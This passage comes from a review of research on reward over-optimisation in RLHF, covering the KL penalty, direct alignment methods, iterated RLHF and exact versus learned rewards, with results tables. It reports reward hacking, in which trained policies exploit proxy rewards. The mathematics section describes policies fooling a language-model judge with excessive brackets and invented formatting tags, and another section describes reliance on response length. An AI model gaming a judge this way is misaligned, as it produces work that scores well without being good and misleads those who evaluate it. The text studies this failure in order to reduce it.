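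Their theory links this stability to reward accuracy by assuming that similar responses can differ only slightly in true reward. If two similar responses differ greatly in proxy reward, the proxy must then be wrong about how they compare. A policy that rarely produces such pairs avoids this kind of error. The proof also assumes that responses vary continuously and that the policy chooses them with normally distributed noise, which is not how language models work. It doesn't cover a proxy that is wrong over a whole region of similar responses. The three-response example shows a further limit, because the gradient of the average reward is nearly zero once the policy gives the padded answer almost every time, even though over-optimisation is then complete.

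The researchers also tested whether a KL penalty improves on early stopping alone. They trained models of three sizes to follow instructions, and GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the preference labels and judged the final responses. Every run used early stopping based on the win rate during training, and the researchers tuned the strength of each penalty. The table gives win rates against reference responses, in percent:

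| Method | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 |
| No penalty | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 |
| Penalty on large gradients | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

The KL penalty beat early stopping alone by 4 to 9 points. Part of this gain could come from tuning, since the researchers could pick the best of several KL weights but had no such choice for the runs without a penalty. The difference from Gao and colleagues' results may also come from the training algorithm. Ackermann and colleagues made only one update per batch of responses, so they did not need PPO's limit on how far the policy can move between updates. In Gao and colleagues' runs, that limit may already have had much of the penalty's effect. Neither experiment settles the prediction about β, because the win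 rates in the table are not for policies at the same distance from the reference.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO, IPO and SLiC, three methods that need no separate reward model. SLiC's loss ignores a pair once the policy separates the two responses by a fixed margin. The researchers fine-tuned models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of summaries, using seven values of β. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones on 256 held-out prompts, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

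All three methods over-optimised. As the KL divergence grew, win rates rose and then fell. With a small β, most runs did best after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse as they moved further from the reference. The smallest model moved furthest and began to over-optimise almost immediately.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, although a quadratic in d fitted them about as well. The fits pool runs with different values of β, and some include checkpoints from partway through training. The good fits suggest that distance from the reference predicts quality fairly well, regardless of how a run reached that distance.

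IPO over-optimised least, and the largest model trained with it showed little or no decline. This somewhat supports the stability account, because IPO's loss contains a Tikhonov penalty. But IPO also stayed closer to the reference at the same β, which may be the only reason it over-optimised less.

Another result from Rafailov and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the stability account. They measured each policy's loss on held-out comparisons and how often it ranked the preferred response higher. Among models of the same size, neither measure was clearly related to the win rate. Stability can help a learner do well on new comparisons, but in these experiments doing well on them did not mean writing better summaries.

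A tight KL budget did not prevent the policy from exploiting simple features. A response's length predicted its log density ratio better in small models than in large ones, and better under tight KL budgets than under loose ones. The researchers hypothesise that a model with little capacity or a tight KL budget relies more on simple features. Adding a correction for length did not remove the over-optimisation.

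### Fresh comparisons in each round

Gao and colleagues also used their formula to predict the effect of collecting fresh comparisons and retraining the reward model in each round. If a policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, and the constants a and b stay the same, the final gold reward is higher than with a single round by b · d · log k. Going from one round to two adds 0.69 · b · d, going from two to three adds another 0.41 · b · d, and going from three to four adds another 0.29 · b · d.

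Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters, a policy of 410 million and proxy reward models of 70 or 160 million. They ran most versions with eight random seeds. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, the versions that restarted from the original model kept the gold reward positive even at high divergences. However, the improvements shrank after the third round, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

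The KL penalty had almost no part in this. Its weight was 0.0001, so at a divergence of 200 it lowered the objective by only 0.02. The new comparisons prevented the collapse. In one version, each reward model was trained only on the latest round's comparisons, which covered 1,000 instructions, the same number as in the first round. This version also avoided the collapse. This suggests that the improvement came mainly from which responses the labels covered, since the sample was no larger.

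Larger samples also helped. Training each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far gave the highest gold rewards, especially at divergences between 50 and 200. Averaging the scores of the reward models from each round came close to this with the larger proxies but fell short with the smaller ones.

Wolf and colleagues also got the best results when they restarted the policy from the original model in each round. When they continued from the latest policy, it did not recover from over-optimisation in the early rounds, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. This differs from Gao and colleagues' prediction, which assumes that every round continues from the previous policy and adds to the distance covered.

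### The same problems with an exact and an inexact reward

If the KL penalty mainly protects against errors in the reward, it should help less when a program can check the answers. Ackermann and colleagues tested this on school mathematics problems. In one set of runs, a program checked the answer. In the other, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters received the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. The table gives accuracy on new problems, in percent:

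| Reward | Policy size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Penalty on large gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Program | 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Language model | 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Language model | 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

With the program as judge, the KL penalty made no real difference to the larger policy and lowered the smaller one's accuracy by 8 points. With the language model as judge, the larger policy's accuracy fell to 1.9% without a penalty but rose to 55.5% with one. Without a penalty, policies had learned to exploit the judge with excessive brackets and invented formatting tags. With the same judge, the penalty changed the smaller policy's accuracy by 3.5 points, which is about the size of the variation between its three runs.

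This is the clearest evidence that the penalty can protect the true reward without reducing sampling error in the reward. Nobody fitted the judge to a sample of preferences for this task, so there were no labels to replace and no variation between reward models for the penalty to limit. The policy was trained on a sample of problems, but a trick based on brackets and tags should work about as well on new problems as on the training problems. The penalty helped by keeping the policy away from responses that the judge consistently overrated.

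The theory of natural-gradient training also suggests why developers can often drop the penalty when the reward is exact. Müller and Cayci show that unpenalised training converges to the policy closest to the reference among those with the highest possible reward. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, that policy gives only correct answers, in the same proportions as the reference does. For a problem that the reference solves a quarter of the time, the policy's KL divergence from the reference is log 4, or about 1.39, and ideal training would never move further than that, even with no penalty.

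Real training can still go wrong with an exact reward. On a harder set of mathematics problems, Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with no penalty. After the first 250 steps, its accuracy rose from 87.0% to 87.9% on the easiest fifth of problems but fell from 15.2% to 14.3% on the hardest fifth. With a penalty on large gradients, accuracy improved on both.

### Do resampled data lead to different policies?

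None of these experiments directly tests the prediction about resampled data. Ackermann and colleagues came closest when they ran their whole pipeline three times for the 1.5-billion-parameter model on the instruction-following task. Each time, they trained a new starting model, sampled a new dataset, fitted a new reward model and tuned the reinforcement learning again. Because everything changed at once, the three runs cannot isolate the effect of the comparisons. The paper also reports win rates rather than how much the policies differed.

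Chance affects how badly a policy over-optimises. In some of Wolf and colleagues' runs, each round started from a mixture of the previous round's initial and final weights. The gold reward improved on average over the rounds, but the seeds that had over-optimised strongly did not recover.

Rafailov and colleagues built a small decision tree with 27 possible sequences, trained a policy on three example sequences, and then applied DPO to a single comparison. Much of the probability moved to sequences that appeared in neither the examples nor the comparison. Repeating the run with the same data and β gave different results, because many policies fit one comparison equally well. A classical stability bound would not describe this variation, since the data did not change.

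A direct test would repeat Anthropic's 2022 split-data experiment at several values of β and add a gold model to measure the errors that the reward models share. If the stability account is right, errors specific to one sample should make up most of the overstatement of reward and should shrink as β grows.

### How developers use the penalty in 2026

The KL penalty is still standard when the reward comes from a model trained on human preferences. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook from August 2026, describes it as a typical part of RLHF, often with the instruction-tuned model as the reference. Some developers add other restraints. For example, InstructGPT was also trained on ordinary text during reinforcement learning to preserve its general abilities.

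Developers disagree more about whether to use the penalty when a program can check the reward. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 removed it, while those of Kimi K2 kept it. The argument for removing it is that it slows learning and limits useful changes to the policy. Developers who keep it mostly want training to run smoothly, which is a different aim from preventing over-optimisation.

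Even for learned rewards, the KL penalty now has alternatives. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* argues that the penalty is not essential to RLHF. Resetting the reference, collecting fresh comparisons and penalising large gradients have each outperformed a fixed KL penalty in at least one experiment, mostly on models with at most 3 billion parameters.
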